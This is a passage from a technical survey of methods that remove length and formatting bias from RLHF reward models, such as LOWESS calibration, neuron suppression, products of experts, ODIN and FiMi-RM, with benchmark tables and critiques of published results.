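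A better sign is that the method changes the scores of biased reward models more than those of unbiased ones. Huang and colleagues measured the share of preference pairs that each correction reversed. For LOWESS, that share had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the strength of the model's length bias, compared with 0.68 for the local mean. The fixed penalty reversed no pairs for some models that strongly favored long answers.

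The method also improved RewardBench results with only a few hundred scored responses, though sparse data hurt the local mean more than LOWESS. On 46 implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more likely DPO has made it, the local mean gained 0.67 points on average, but one model fell from 71.5 to 49.9. LOWESS gained 1.6 points on average, and its largest loss was 3.7 points.

### Other scorers and other features

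An AI judge that compares two answers gives the probability p that one beats the other, rather than a score for each. Huang and colleagues convert this probability to a margin, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit the curve to the margin as a function of the difference in length. Applying this method to GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.927 to 0.974. AlpacaEval's own regression reached 0.975 in the same comparison.

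Calibration also made reward models harder to game with wordier answers when they served as judges. Across the eight models, gameability fell from 21–38% to 9–12%.

To correct for formatting, Huang and colleagues set c to the number of headers, lists and bold strings. Calibrating for this feature alone raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average. Calibrating for length and formatting together, using two-dimensional LOWESS, raised them by 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 for length alone. They suggest this is because the two features overlap and the distance measure weights them equally when selecting neighboring responses. The problem should get worse with more features, because fewer responses are close together in all of them.

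### Overcorrection on RM-Bench

Unlike the older RewardBench, *RM-Bench* (2024) controls how length relates to quality. It presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the Hard split. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that responds to content does well on all three splits, while one that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

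Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran this test on two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. They compared the fixed penalty, LOWESS calibration and their own method, which suppresses selected neurons.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
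| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX | LOWESS | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| FsfairX | Neuron suppression | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| GRM | None | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| GRM | LOWESS | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| GRM | Neuron suppression | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |

Calibration raised FsfairX's score by 30 points on Hard and lowered it by 29 on Easy, so its overall score stayed flat. Shinoda and colleagues see this as the usual trade-off of debiasing methods, but a fall on Easy isn't harmful in itself, because a biased reward model gets some of those pairs right only by favoring the more elaborate response. The gap between the two splits is more informative. For GRM it shrank from 41 points to under 3, which is close to ideal. For FsfairX it went from 39 points in favor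 of elaborate answers to 20 points against them, so calibration replaced one style bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction.

On the Normal split, where style favors neither response, both reward models lost between one and two points after calibration. The loss is modest, but it means that the subtraction also changed some correct judgments about content.

The same correction worked much better for FsfairX on RewardBench. Shinoda and colleagues held out 500 RewardBench pairs for tuning and divided the rest by which response was longer. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% where the better response was shorter, and fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. Calibrating for length also raised accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, from 75.6% to 87.0%, presumably because long answers tend to have more paragraphs. GRM already had almost no length bias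 on RewardBench, and calibration slightly lowered its overall accuracy there.

Shinoda and colleagues also labeled preference data with the corrected scores. Without correction, FsfairX scored the longer response higher in 63% of pairs and GRM did so in 55%. Calibration changed these figures to 42% and 53%, and the fixed penalty changed them to 41% and 26%. The same penalty coefficient thus again affected the two reward models differently. Since the responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the 42% for FsfairX suggests that calibration can overcorrect outside RM-Bench too.

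### One curve for every prompt

Reward models are trained by comparing answers to the same prompt, but Huang and colleagues fit their curve to responses from all prompts together. The curve can therefore show a length effect that doesn't exist within any single prompt. For example, essay requests might get answers of about 2,000 characters with an average score of 3, while simple factual questions get answers of about 300 characters with an average score of 1. Even if length has no effect on scores within each prompt, the pooled curve rises steeply with length. Subtracting it then wrongly penalizes the longer of two essays.

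Fein and colleagues tested for this with five reward models. They generated 64 responses to each prompt, fit the curve on one set of prompts and measured its effect on another. For AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, so the curve carried over to new prompts. But the average strength of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration, including for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions.

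| Reward model | AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 |

Calibration worked well for DeBERTa, which had a strong length bias. The four newer models showed little length bias between answers to the same GSM8K question, but calibration gave all of them a clear preference for longer answers. This is probably because harder questions get longer solutions and lower scores, which makes the pooled curve fall with length. Subtracting that curve then raises the scores of longer answers to every question. On AlpacaEval prompts, the error was in the opposite direction, and all four newer models favored shorter answers after calibration.

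A developer could avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the curve, which requires several responses per prompt. Lamparth and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results for a version of the correction that doesn't change when all scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. On GSM8K, choosing the best of 64 answers with scores calibrated by the pooled version lowered accuracy by only about one point on average. Still, a low pooled correlation is weak evidence that the reward is free of length bias where a policy would exploit it.

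### Suppressing bias-related neurons

A curve fitted to character counts applies the same correction to 500 characters of padding as to 500 characters of useful explanation. Two methods from 2026 instead change the reward model's internal activations to try to remove only the part of the score that comes from length or style.

Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activation tracks one of five style features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature on the 500 held-out RewardBench pairs, and select the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, they set those neurons to their median activations. Both responses in a pair then have the same values at these neurons, so differences there can't affect the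 comparison. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the goal is a controlled direct effect, but they hold the neurons constant instead of the measured length.

The intervention changes only 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX, most of them in the early layers. In one example, FsfairX scored a long, heavily formatted and false explanation of autumn leaf color slightly higher (−3.031) than a short, correct one (−3.047). After the intervention, the correct explanation scored higher (−3.063 versus −3.125).

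The effects on RM-Bench are small too. Suppression narrowed GRM's gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 39 and widened FsfairX's from 39 to 40. Suppression avoids the trade-off seen with LOWESS mainly because it leaves most of the bias in place. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that their tuning selected too few neurons in FsfairX. They also found that policies trained on the resulting labels improved on most measures, so the method may do more than these accuracy figures show. Users need access to the reward model's internals and have to choose the five features in advance.

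### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues work on the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer of the reward model converts into a score. They collect hidden states for verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. For a new response with hidden state h, they remove the component along this direction:

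$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the new score is

$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

This method also subtracts a correction from the finished score. The quantity p·h measures how verbose the response looks inside the reward model, and w·p is how much the score rises or falls per unit of p·h. The correction adapts to the scale of the scores and works in either direction, so it can also help reward models that penalize long answers.

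The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
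| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

The correction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models while barely changing their accuracy on concise answers. DeBERTa did no better than guessing without its preference for verbose answers, which shows how much of its apparent skill came from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On RewardBench2, the same correction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. Judged by correlation alone, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased, yet it removed most of that model's unfair penalty on verbose correct answers in mathematics. Adjusting the model's scores toward zero correlation would have increased that penalty.

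Within prompts, the probe also did better than the pooled curve, with an average correlation strength of 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K. Part of this advantage comes from how Fein and colleagues built the AlpacaEval probe. They contrasted the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, so differences between prompts largely canceled out. A length curve fitted within prompts would share that benefit, but they didn't test one. They also built this probe separately instead of reusing the one from GSM8K, because the best direction depends on the kind of text.

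Removing one direction works only if the bias lies mostly along it. For length, a simple classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, and removing a single direction brought its accuracy much closer to chance in three of them. In the smallest, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the classifier still worked fairly well after the removal, so that model seems to represent length in several directions. Fein and colleagues had much less success removing the tendency to reward agreement with the user. On GSM8K questions, their correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B favor agreement much less often when the user was right (96% to 28%) and more often when the user was wrong (76% to 89%).

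## Training a reward model alongside a bias-only expert

The corrections described so far start from a finished reward model. Joint training is meant to keep the length effect out of the reward model by adding a temporary bias-only expert during training. Researchers developed this technique in 2019 for language models that relied on quirks in their training data, and Shen and colleagues applied it to reward models in 2023.

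### Products of experts

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2000) proposed combining several probability models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. Each model, or expert, can then specialize in one constraint, because a very low probability from a single expert is enough to rule out an outcome.

When there are only two possible outcomes, multiplying probabilities is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose one expert gives a response a 60% chance of winning a comparison (odds of 1.5) and another gives it 80% (odds of 4). Multiplying the odds gives 6, or a chance of about 86%, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 70%.

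Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of winning are the difference in reward, so multiplying odds means adding reward margins. Let m be the main expert's margin, which is its reward for the response the labeler chose minus its reward for the rejected one. Let b be the bias-only expert's margin for the same pair. The training loss for the product is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m + b)$$

In Hinton's product of experts, all the experts stay in the finished model, but to remove a bias, the developer trains with the full product and then keeps only the main expert.

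### The two-stage version

This use of the idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the training examples and often produced contradictions by adding "not", so a model can do well by looking for such words. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It got 61.8% of the examples right on a standard dataset, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label.

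He and colleagues and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, arrived at the same remedy at about the same time:

1. Train a bias-only model on features that carry the shortcut, such as the hypothesis alone, and then freeze it.
2. Train the main model with the frozen model's log-probabilities or raw scores added to its own, updating only the main model.
3. Use the main model alone.

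Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. They divide an example x into the part that carries the bias, x_b, and everything else, x_rest. If the two parts are independent once the label c is known, then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x_{\text{rest}})\, \frac{p(c \mid x_b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model estimates p(c | x_b). Training the product to match the labels encourages the main model to estimate p(c | x_rest), the prediction without the bias. When the responses in preference data are in random order, each label has probability one half, so p(c) drops out.

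Applied to length, the independence condition means that once you know which response won, its extra length gives no information about the rest of its content. That can't be strictly true, because more complete answers tend to be longer.

### Why the main expert learns less of the shortcut

The derivative of the loss with respect to the main expert's margin is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial m} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m + b)\big)$$

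The factor 1 − σ(m + b) sets how strongly a pair trains the main expert to raise the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. At the start of training, m is about zero, so this factor depends almost entirely on the bias-only expert.

| Bias-only margin b | Chance it gives the chosen response | Weight on the main expert |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |

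The main expert therefore learns about a seventh as much from a pair where length correctly predicts the preferred response as from a pair where length predicts the wrong one.

These weights can cancel a length preference exactly. Suppose the longer response wins 63% of the time, roughly as in one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. A well-fitted bias-only expert then gives the longer response a margin of log(0.63/0.37), or 0.53. Each pair that the longer response wins has a weight of 0.37, and each pair that it loses has a weight of 0.63. The total push toward longer responses is 0.63 × 0.37, and the total push toward shorter ones is 0.37 × 0.63, so the main expert gets no net push toward either. Without the bias-only expert, every pair would have a weight of 0.50, and the push toward longer responses would be greater by 0.13.

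The cancellation depends on the bias-only expert estimating the size of the length effect correctly, because the main expert learns the remainder. If the bias-only expert gives longer responses a margin of only 0.20, the main expert learns the other 0.33. If it gives them 1.00, the main expert learns a margin of −0.47 and favors shorter responses.

The method also gives a low weight to pairs in which a good long answer beats a bad short one, even though these pairs contain useful information about quality. Clark and colleagues note that this effectively shrinks the training set. He and colleagues found that their models converged slowly, so they doubled the training time for BERT, a pretrained language model. If the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly, the weights all approach zero and the main model learns nothing.

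### Choosing the bias-only model

In their experiments, He and colleagues tried three bias-only models and tested the resulting main models on HANS, a test set where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. For example, the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy on MNLI, the ordinary benchmark, for BERT and for a much simpler attention model. The last column is BERT's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, on three types of HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

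| Bias-only model | Its own MNLI accuracy | Simple model, MNLI | BERT, MNLI | BERT, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.2 | 84.5 | 6.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Bag of words | 66.1 | 56.3 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| Hand-picked overlap features | 65.4 | 58.8 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

Every bias-only model greatly improved BERT's performance on HANS but slightly reduced it on MNLI. The hand-picked features worked best because He and colleagues designed them to capture word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests for.

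The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, is an example of a bias-only model that is too capable. The words in a sentence carry some of its meaning as well as shortcuts, and once the bias-only model has learned both, learning either does little to reduce the main model's training loss. The simple attention model lost 16 points on MNLI. He and colleagues suggest that this model discarded useful information and had too little capacity to learn much beyond a bag of words.

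A bias-only model that is too limited causes a different problem by leading the main model to overcorrect. Clark and colleagues started each hypothesis with a digit that usually matched the label and ended it with a marker that showed whether the digit was reliable. The bias-only model received only the digit, while the main model received both. When the marker showed that the digit was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution. On test data with random digits, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by an unreliable digit, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

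The same thing could happen with length. Suppose labelers give longer essays an average margin of 1.0 but don't care about the length of arithmetic answers. A bias-only expert that sees only length might learn a margin of 0.5 for both. The main expert can read the prompt, so it would learn to add 0.5 for longer essays and subtract 0.5 for longer arithmetic answers. These two biases could average out to zero in a check across all prompts.

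Clark and colleagues multiply the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a learned weight that depends on the example, which nearly eliminated the overcorrection in the digit experiment. On a visual question-answering test, it raised accuracy from 39.9% for the plain product to 48.7%. But on a reading test, the learned weight fell close to zero and the benefit disappeared, because the main model had learned the shortcut itself. A penalty that keeps the bias-only model active fixed this, but Clark and colleagues tuned its strength on the test data.

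Even when training with a bias-only expert succeeds, it changes only how the main model uses the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that debiasing can make a bias easier to extract from a model. A low correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't mean that the reward model has stopped representing length.

### Training both models at once

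Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the bias-only model and the main model in a single run. This saves a training stage but loses the safeguard of having the bias-only model learn the shortcut before the main model starts. Neither model knows the shortcut at the start, and each pair updates both with the same weight, 1 − σ(m + b), so how much of the shortcut each learns depends on which learns it faster.

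Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also offer an alternative to the product, which they call debiased focal loss. It multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks when the bias-only model is already right:

$$\text{loss} = -(1 - p_{\text{bias}})^{\gamma}\, \log p_{\text{main}}$$

Here p_bias and p_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 throughout. In the example where longer responses win 63% of the time, the pushes toward longer and shorter responses would cancel with γ = 1, as they do with the product. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.14 for pairs that the longer response wins and 0.40 for the others, so the main model would favor the shorter response 63% of the time. That may help on a test set designed so that the shortcut fails, but a reward model trained this way would be biased toward shorter responses.

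### Shen and colleagues' reward model

Shen and colleagues trained the two models together as a product of experts. The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter language model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The bias-only expert is the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model.

Both experts read the same prompts and responses, and neither receives the length as a number. Shen and colleagues rely on three differences to steer the length effect into the bias-only expert:

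- **Size.** A smaller model should tend to learn simpler patterns.
- **Learning rate.** A higher learning rate should let the bias-only expert pick up those patterns before the main expert does. Shen and colleagues describe it as typically three times the main expert's, but the settings they list are 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 1.6.
- **Noise.** Random Gaussian noise added to the bias-only expert's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, should obscure the meaning of the text. The number of tokens stays the same, so the length remains visible.

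The learning rates affect how much of the length effect each expert learns. If each expert were just a single length coefficient, starting at zero and trained by plain gradient descent, the two coefficients would grow in proportion to their learning rates. The main expert would keep 25% of the length effect if the bias-only expert's learning rate were three times its own, and 38% if it were 1.6 times its own. Real networks don't follow this rule, and a large pretrained model may pick up length quickly even at a low learning rate. But the example shows that a faster bias-only expert reduces the main expert's share without necessarily bringing it to zero.

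Shen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the main expert alone produced shorter answers than reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. The bias-only expert is about 8% of the main expert's size, so it adds little compute to training.

### A problem with the published formula

Shen and colleagues write the combined reward as

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \text{Softmax}\big(\log r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + \log r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)\big)$$

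Clark and colleagues use the same form, but their inputs are probabilities, which are never negative. A reward can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number isn't a real number. In Shen and colleagues' results, the ordinary BLOOMZ reward model gives several sets of responses an average score of about −1.

The softmax causes a second problem. Shen and colleagues put its outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, into the Bradley-Terry loss. Two such values differ by at most 1, so the model can't give the chosen response more than about a 73% chance of winning.

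A product of experts usually adds the two rewards, which gives the loss −log σ(m + b). Shen and colleagues probably intended this, since the logarithm of a probability is a raw score up to a constant. Anyone reproducing the method from the formula has to make that correction, and the weights derived above apply only to the corrected version.

### Effects on accuracy and length correlation

Shen and colleagues trained and tested their reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which records which of two assistant responses people chose. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher. The table's column headings are their labels for three versions of the BLOOMZ reward model.

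| Accuracy | Vanilla | w/o PoE | w/o Input Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main expert | 66.94% | 67.11% | 67.53% |
| Bias-only expert | – | 66.73% | 66.58% |

The labels can't be right, because a model trained without the product of experts ("PoE") would have no bias-only expert to measure. The figures make sense if "w/o" should read "with", so that the second version adds the product of experts and the third also adds the noise. This reading also matches Shen and colleagues' conclusion that both parts improve accuracy.

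On that reading, the full method gains 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training. A gain that small could be chance in a single run, since an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about half a point even with 8,000 test pairs. It is safer to conclude that the method didn't hurt accuracy on data resembling the training set. That is still a decent result, because He and colleagues' main models usually lost some accuracy on such data.

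Shen and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and response length for main experts built on three language models. One of these, Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions.

| Main expert | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 → 0.235 | 0.393 → 0.299 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 → 0.242 | 0.277 → 0.221 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 → 0.135 | 0.177 → 0.149 |

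The rank correlation fell by 39% for BLOOMZ, 24% for Alpaca and only 8% for LLaMA, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias. LOWESS calibration left much less correlation, though only on the data used to fit it. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate.

### What the bias-only expert learned

The bias-only expert is surprisingly accurate, at about 66.6%, which is almost as high as the ordinary reward model. It would be unlikely to do this well if it had learned only length.

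In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, always choosing the longer response matched the labels at most 63.1% of the time. The ordinary BLOOMZ reward has a rank correlation of only 0.387 with length, so most of what it learned must be something other than length. The bias-only expert is nearly as accurate, so it has probably learned much of the same thing. The noise also hid little of the meaning, since the bias-only expert's accuracy differs by only 0.15 points between the two versions.

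A separate experiment complicates the picture. Shen and colleagues varied the size of the BLOOMZ experts and reported these accuracies:

| Accuracy by size | 560M | 1.7B | 3B | 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main expert | 57.1% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 67.5% |
| Bias-only expert | 56.4% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 66.7% |

The main expert's accuracy falls along with the bias-only expert's, so the two experts in each column were probably the same size. A 560-million-parameter bias-only expert gets 56.4%, which is about what a length rule could achieve. The bias-only expert's 66.6% in the main comparison matches the figure for 7.1 billion parameters. Either the bias-only expert in that comparison was as large as the main expert, or one of the tables contains an error. If it was that large, the accuracy gain comes from a different setup than the one Shen and colleagues describe, which pairs a small bias-only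 expert with a large main expert.

Two equally capable experts can divide the reward without separating length from quality. For example, each could learn half of the ordinary reward, including half of the length effect. Their sum would equal the ordinary reward, so the training loss would be the same. Each expert would also rank responses exactly as the ordinary reward model does, so discarding one would change neither the accuracy nor the correlation with length. The drop in correlation for BLOOMZ shows that its experts didn't divide the reward this evenly, but the small drop for LLaMA is close to this outcome.

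The training loss can't rule out such a division because it depends only on the sum. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the bias-free part of the data generally can't be identified without a measured stand-in for the bias or further assumptions. Size, learning rate and noise encourage a useful division but don't guarantee one. Later methods, such as the one in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), therefore fit the length bias explicitly.

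### Results as a baseline in later work

By 2025 researchers were using the product of experts mainly as a baseline for newer methods. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two language models against several reward models and tested them on nine benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, reading and programming. The table gives the average scores.

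| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, no length correction | 63.31 | 56.94 |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| Product of experts | 63.14 | 57.85 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.20 | 59.25 |

The product of experts did slightly worse than the uncorrected reward model for one policy and about a point better for the other. It beat the fixed penalty for both policies but did much worse than Li and colleagues' own method, which trains the reward model's internal representation to carry less information about which response is longer.

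This may not be an exact test of Shen and colleagues' design. Li and colleagues describe that design as a reward model with an extra head that predicts a length score, but Shen and colleagues used a separate network that never received a length target. Li and colleagues also criticize the design for relying on heuristics to separate length from quality, which is fair given the bias-only expert's accuracy.

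Li and colleagues' data show another limit of learning the bias from preference labels. In their training set, the chosen responses average 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. Yet an ordinary reward model trained on this set tended to give longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench, with a linear correlation of 0.533 between length and score. A bias-only expert that learned length from these labels would probably learn to favor shorter responses. It then couldn't absorb a preference for longer ones that came from elsewhere, such as the language model the reward model started from, and might even push the main expert further toward favoring length.

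## Joint training that tells the bias component what to learn

Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert never receives the length of a response as a number, and its high accuracy suggests that it learned much of what makes a response good. Later designs measure the bias feature and include it in the training loss. *ODIN* gives much the same reason for this as Ng and colleagues, which is that the parts of a reward generally can't be separated without supervision or further assumptions. Length is easy to supervise because a developer can count tokens.

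### ODIN: separate outputs for length and quality

*ODIN* puts two final linear layers, or heads, on the same network features. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The second head adds only one vector of weights, whereas Shen and colleagues needed a second language model.

The ranking loss is the product-of-experts loss, −log σ(m + b), where m is now the margin in quality score and b the margin in length score. Because this loss depends only on their sum, a second loss ties the heads to the measured length L, in tokens:

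$$\text{length loss} = \big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here ρ is the linear correlation across the responses in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.

A third loss, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle, so that they use different directions in the features. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both extra losses, so *ODIN* normalizes the weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the reward.

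*ODIN* tests the method on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations ranked by volunteers, with reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The chosen response is longer in 66% of the test pairs. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between length and reward, overall accuracy, and separate accuracies for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where the rejected response is longer.

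| Reward model | Rank correlation | Overall accuracy | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Both extra losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears, while accuracy falls by less than one point. The length loss accounts for most of the drop in correlation, and the orthogonality loss changes little on these measures.

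The last two columns are less encouraging, because the quality head is still 37 points more accurate when the chosen response is longer than when it is shorter. The gap for the ordinary reward model is 47.5 points. These figures imply that the quality head picks the longer response in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%. A reward model with the same overall accuracy, but equally accurate in both groups, would pick it in about 56%. Some of the remaining preference for length may be justified, since longer answers can be better, but the correlation of 0.008 does not reflect that preference.

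One likely reason is that *ODIN* computes the correlation separately for the chosen and the rejected responses in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. That correlation can be zero even when longer answers to every prompt earn higher rewards. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 300 tokens and rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, while the answers to another have 500 and 700 tokens and rewards of 0 and 1. The longer answer to each prompt earns one point more, yet the correlation across all four answers is zero. The network can reach such a solution easily, because lowering all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the ranking loss. Huang and colleagues' pooled length curve has the same weakness.

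### FiMi-RM: a fitted length curve inside training

A reward can also have zero linear correlation with length and still depend on it, for example by peaking at medium length. Zhao and colleagues' FiMi-RM fits a flexible curve to the length effect, then trains the reward model so that its rewards no longer follow that curve.

Training begins with a warm-up, in which the reward model learns from the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and acquires its usual length bias. Next, a small network f learns to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. It converts the length into 32 features, much as a transformer encodes the position of a word, and passes them through a few layers. It is trained to maximize the absolute correlation between its output and the reward.

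In the final stage, the two networks take turns, switching every eight steps. The curve network refits the current length effect while the reward model stays fixed. Then the reward model trains with the curve fixed, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \big|\rho\big(r, f(L)\big)\big|$$

Here m is the reward model's own margin. The developer keeps the reward model and drops the curve.

FiMi-RM brings the central tool of post-hoc adjustment, a curve fitted to reward against length, into training. The function of length that correlates most strongly with the reward is the average reward at each length, up to a change of scale. Huang and colleagues estimate this curve with LOWESS and subtract it once. FiMi-RM instead changes the reward model's weights until no function of length predicts the reward, refitting the curve as the bias changes shape. Subtraction shifts the rewards of equally long responses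 by the same amount, so it can't change how they rank against each other, but retraining can.

FiMi-RM also differs from a product of experts because the curve never enters the ranking loss. The length head in *ODIN* can account for labels that favor longer responses, but FiMi-RM's reward model has to fit those labels by itself while a penalty discourages it from using length. The ranking loss and the penalty therefore conflict whenever length predicts the label.

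Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In the fitted curve for the biased reward model, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore undercorrect short responses or overcorrect long ones.

The next table compares accuracy on about 5,000 test pairs, in 58% of which the chosen response is longer.

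| Correction | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5-7B, rejected longer | Gemma2-9B, chosen longer | Gemma2-9B, rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM shrank the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 points to 3 for Gemma. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and rose from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. *ODIN* again left a gap of about 20 points in both models.

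These results are better evidence than a correlation, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt. They are somewhat surprising, since FiMi-RM's curve also pools all prompts and could have missed a bias within prompts. Equal accuracy may not be the right goal, however. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the correct reward may depend on length.

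Zhao and colleagues count Huang and colleagues' LOWESS among the methods that assume a linear length effect, which is misleading because a LOWESS curve can bend. They also didn't include it in their experiments, so it's unclear how much FiMi-RM gains from fitting the curve during training instead of afterward.

### CoLD: correcting the score of each reasoning step

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the finished answer. They found that these models gave higher scores to steps padded without any change in meaning.

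Their bias estimator is a 500-million-parameter language model trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. As in Shen and colleagues' design, the estimator receives noisy input. The noise here shifts each token's ID, which replaces the token with another but keeps the step the same length.

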